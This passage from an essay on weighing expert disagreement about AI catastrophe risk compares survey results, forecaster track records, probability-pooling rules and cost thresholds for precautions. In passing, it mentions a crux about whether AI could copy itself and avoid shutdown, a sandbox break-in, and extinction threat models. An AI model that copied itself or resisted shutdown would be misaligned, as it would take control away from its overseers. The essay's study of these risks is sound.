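A reader could go further and accept whatever both camps accept, but experts tend to agree most about the clearest cases. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk and how vulnerable different groups are to each. They counted a rating as a consensus when 90% of the experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". A reader who accepted only the consensus ratings would learn who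 is most vulnerable but little about the moderate cases, which a government with a limited budget also has to decide about.

### Siding with one camp

A layperson could side with the larger camp, but the AI reports do not give a headcount, and the count would mean little if most of that camp had simply followed a few colleagues. The layperson could instead side with the better-qualified camp. The obvious way to identify it is by track record, which the Forecasting Research Institute has tried.

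In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters. The two groups disagreed widely about the long-term dangers, and their accuracy on short-term questions so far gives a reader little basis for choosing between them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the groups were almost equally accurate on the first 38 questions to get answers, and that the more accurate individuals did not lean towards any particular view of the long-term risks.

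On AI alone, the specialists did better. On average, they had given a 24.6% chance to the progress that AI made on four tests, while the superforecasters had given it 9.7%. This favours the specialists somewhat, but the four results largely reflect one surprise, that AI models improved faster than most people expected, so they are closer to one success than to four. The specialists' smaller errors on test scores also don't show that they are right about extinction.

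### Averaging the camps

If neither camp has the better claim, splitting the difference seems fair. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* sets out a philosophical argument for something like this, at least among the experts themselves: people who disagree should remember that they may be mistaken and adjust their estimates because others differ. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a stronger result, that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same probabilities and all know one another's current estimates. The paper also notes doubts about whether real people start from the same probabilities. Experts who still disagree after years of argument probably started from different ones.

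Two common ways of averaging the camps' estimates give both camps equal weight, but one produces an answer about five times the other. The plain average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%. The other method is to average the odds geometrically, which means multiplying them and taking the square root. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. The square root of 9 times 999 is about 95, so the combined odds are 1 to 95, or about 1%.

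The sceptics' degree of confidence barely affects the plain average. If they lowered their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the plain average would stay at about 5%, while the geometric average would fall to about 0.1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that the geometric method gives real weight to experts' low probabilities. It can give them too much weight, because a single estimate of zero brings the whole average to zero. The same work notes that plain averages often do better in practice than more sophisticated methods.

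The methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If the reader averages the camps and then allows for the evidence, the plain average rises from 5% to 35%. If each camp revises its own estimate before the reader averages them, the estimates become 53% and 1%, and their plain average is only 27%. The geometric average comes to 9.5% in either order. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, lists this dependence on order as an objection to plain averages, and *Support for Geometric Pooling* defends the geometric method largely because it fits better with Bayesian updating. But Pettigrew also argues that if a group combines its opinions in any way except a plain or weighted average, there is always some alternative that every member expects to be more accurate.

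Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right pooling rule depends on how the experts arrived at their numbers. The table applies three of their rules to the two camps.

| Method | When it is suitable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | One camp has the correct account, and each is equally likely to be the one | About 5% |
| Geometric average of the odds | The camps are drawing on the same evidence | About 1% |
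| Multiplying the odds, then correcting for the shared starting point | The camps started from the same probability and then found separate evidence | 10% if both started at 0.1%; 0.1% if both started at 10% |

The last row looks odd, but it makes sense given where everyone started. If everyone started at 0.1%, the sceptics have found nothing to change their minds, while the worried camp has found something alarming, so the reader should believe the worried camp. If everyone started at 10%, the sceptics have instead found something reassuring.

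A layperson who can't tell whether Hinton or LeCun understands AI better is mostly unsure whose account is correct, which is a reason to prefer the plain average. Someone who thinks both men have seen the same evidence and each has misjudged it a little has a reason to prefer the geometric average. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend the plain average as a procedure but not as a way of getting closer to the truth. Knowing only that experts disagree therefore doesn't give a reader a number or a method for finding one.

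Taking the median doesn't solve the problem either. In the 2022 forecasts, the median was clearly more accurate than the typical individual. But when a group has two camps, the median depends on which camp is larger. If six worried experts say 10% and five sceptics say 0.1%, the median is 10%, but it drops to 0.1% if one of the six changes sides.

### Keeping a range of probabilities

Readers can keep a set of probabilities instead of merging the estimates into one. The survey *Opinion Pooling* includes this option. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) works out how people could make decisions from such a set using the IPCC's confidence levels.

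Someone has tossed one coin a thousand times, and it landed heads about half the time. Nobody knows anything about a second coin. A person forced to give a probability of heads might say 50% for both, but could reasonably prefer to bet on the first. Similarly, a group of coin experts who all say 50% deserves more confidence than a group split evenly between 0% and 100%, but the average doesn't show this because it is 50% for both groups.

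The simplest cautious rule for using a range of probabilities is to work out each option's average outcome under the probability least favourable to it, then choose the option for which that outcome is least bad. In the invented example this means always planning for 10%, so the sceptics' view has no effect on the decision. Bradley and colleagues think the rule is arguably too cautious.

Their remedy, which comes from earlier work by Hill, is to widen the range as the stakes rise. Someone deciding whether to ride a bus without a ticket can act on a best guess. A government deciding whether to build a nuclear plant near a town should use a range wide enough that it can be highly confident the true probability falls inside.

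In 2013, the IPCC had medium confidence that the chance of climate sensitivity exceeding 6°C was below 10%. Bradley and colleagues drew an illustrative set of probability curves that fitted the IPCC's findings. On those curves, a reader who wanted high confidence could say only that the chance was below 20%. A protective measure might prevent all the damage from such a high sensitivity and cost 15% as much as the damage. A buyer content with medium confidence would plan for a 10% chance and refuse the measure, while one who wanted high confidence would plan for a 20% chance and pay for it. The two could agree completely about the science and differ only in how careful they want to be.

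This is a sensible division of labour, because scientists supply the probabilities and the public decides how much caution it wants. Bradley and colleagues found no case of the IPCC giving the same finding at two levels of confidence. They recommend that it do so where the evidence allows, and that policymakers tell its authors early which levels would be useful.

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill developed the idea further in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (2018). *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that the IPCC could not apply that model coherently and that readers might find the results unclear or misleading. The three replied in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025). They had already admitted in their 2017 paper that there is no common scale for confidence, so one team's "high" may be another team's "medium".

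The AI reports don't give confidence levels for the competing views on loss of control, so readers can't choose a narrower range for small decisions and a wider one for large ones. Readers can still check whether a decision would change anywhere between the two camps' estimates.

### When the split does not matter

Often the decision is the same whichever camp is right. Suppose that the invented catastrophe would cost £10 billion and that a precaution would certainly prevent it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is the probability multiplied by £10 billion, which is £1 billion on the worried camp's estimate and £10 million on the sceptics'. The precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss, so the two estimates lead to different decisions only if it costs between £10 million and £1 billion.

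| Cost of the precaution | Cost divided by loss | Worried camp (10%) | Sceptical camp (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | 0.05% | Take it | Take it |
| £100 million | 1% | Take it | Don't |
| £2 billion | 20% | Don't | Don't |

If a precaution costs £5 million or £2 billion, the reader doesn't need to decide which camp is right, because the camps agree on whether to take it. At £100 million they disagree. At some prices in between, the decision even depends on how the reader averages the camps' estimates. A precaution that costs £200 million, or 2% of the loss, is worth taking by the plain average of 5% but not by the geometric average of 1%.

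Few precautions work perfectly. If the £5 million only halved the chance of catastrophe, the threshold would double to 0.1%, and the sceptics would have no reason to favour or oppose spending it. A precaution may also have drawbacks that don't appear in its budget, such as delaying a useful technology, and the camps may disagree about those too.

This way of thinking could narrow some disputes about AI. LeCun blamed the Hugging Face break-in on leaky sandboxes, so he and Hinton could presumably both support better ones without agreeing about the risk of extinction. They would be much less likely to agree about banning advanced AI, because a ban would do a lot of harm if LeCun is right and little if Hinton is.

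The rule becomes unreliable when the possible loss is almost unlimited. If human extinction counts as an enormous loss, the cost divided by the loss is close to zero, and someone could demand expensive precautions against a one-in-a-trillion danger. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* suggests that before acting on such an argument, people should be able to defend a lower limit for the probability, and should check whether other dangers have an equal claim. A sceptic's estimate is useful here because if even people who think a catastrophe very unlikely put its probability at 0.1%, it is not an invented one-in-a-trillion danger.

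### What readers need to know

To reason like this, readers need each camp's probability for the same event over the same period, but they often don't get it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that when people quote their odds of "doom" from AI, some mean literal extinction and others include lesser disasters.

Careful surveys can seem to contradict each other when they measure different things. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted gave, on average, a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if AI advanced rapidly. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, whereas the institute meant the deaths of more than a tenth of the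 world's population. The 21.5% figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the 1% figure is a median.

Readers also need an estimate of how much a precaution would help. When Saeri and colleagues asked for a rough one, the experts thought that "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts by companies and governments would reduce the 21.5% to 12%. By the rule above, efforts with that effect would be worth up to about 10% of the loss. However, the survey did not specify the efforts, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

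The reasons for a split also matter. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk, sorts disagreements into those over definitions, facts, causes and moral values. A disagreement over definitions may disappear once people agree on what the words mean. New evidence can reduce a disagreement over facts but may do nothing to resolve one over values.

### Asking every expert

Only some dissenters are willing to sign a statement, as two members of the 1980 radiation committee did. Structured expert elicitation instead asks everyone the same questions. Saeri and colleagues used a version called the Delphi method. Experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what their colleagues wrote, and may revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to differ from a famous colleague. The extra rounds let people correct misunderstandings, so any disagreement that remains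 is more likely to be real.

The rounds did not remove every misunderstanding. When answering about the welfare of AI systems, some experts were thinking of harm to the systems and others of harm to people. An average of those answers would have meant very little, and Saeri and colleagues left them out of their main charts.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that it had to correct an early account of the results, which had presented predictions of how the panel would vote as probabilities. An error like this is hard for a layperson to notice, but outside readers caught it because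 the institute had published its questions.

### Bringing opponents together

Elicitation measures a disagreement but often does little to explain it. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design decisive tests together, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Psychologists can often run such tests. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), for instance, describes two studies with 6,181 participants that tested three hypotheses about how people's politics relate to their willingness to revise beliefs given evidence. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so opponents in the AI dispute have to look for earlier events that would change their minds.

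The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

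In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 started at 25%, and the sceptics' started at 0.1%. The estimates ended at 20% and 0.12%, and many participants who had changed theirs did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The paper concludes that lack of effort or understanding probably doesn't explain why the groups still disagreed, since each could summarise the other's case well. One reader commented that the sceptics' summary had left out the worried group's main point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

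The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. This is less surprising given the institute's point that if one question could settle most of a dispute, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

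The disagreement came largely from different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, as it usually has. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A layperson can understand these assumptions without knowing how a neural network works, but deciding which are right is still hard.

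The study also found areas of agreement that the headline figures don't show. Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. They disagreed far more about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Many sceptics considered even their own low estimates worryingly high.

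This study showed readers the two sides' numbers, their shared beliefs and what each side would count as evidence, which is much more than they would learn from a statement that some experts worry and others don't. It was small and its participants were hand-picked, so the figures can't show how many experts belong to each camp. A version has since appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

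The institute's later surveys cover more people and show some opinions changing. In spring 2026 it repeated a question about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them had shrunk by about half. Both groups were rating only the size of AI's effects, which could be good or bad.

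In the next survey, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. That is a fivefold difference, while the two groups in the 2023 experiment ended with estimates more than a hundredfold apart. The comparison is rough because the events are not quite the same, but it suggests that learning how fast AI will improve would leave much of that dispute unresolved.

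### Questions to ask about a split

Readers can ask these questions of any report that records a split among experts:

- Do the experts all mean the same event, and by what date?
- What probability, or range of probabilities, does each camp give?
- How many experts are in each camp, and how did the authors find out?
- Are the camps interpreting the same evidence differently, or does each have evidence that the other lacks?
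- What do both camps accept?
- What would a precaution cost, how much of the loss would it prevent, and would both camps think it worth the price?
- What would change each camp's mind, and has any of it happened since the authors finished writing?
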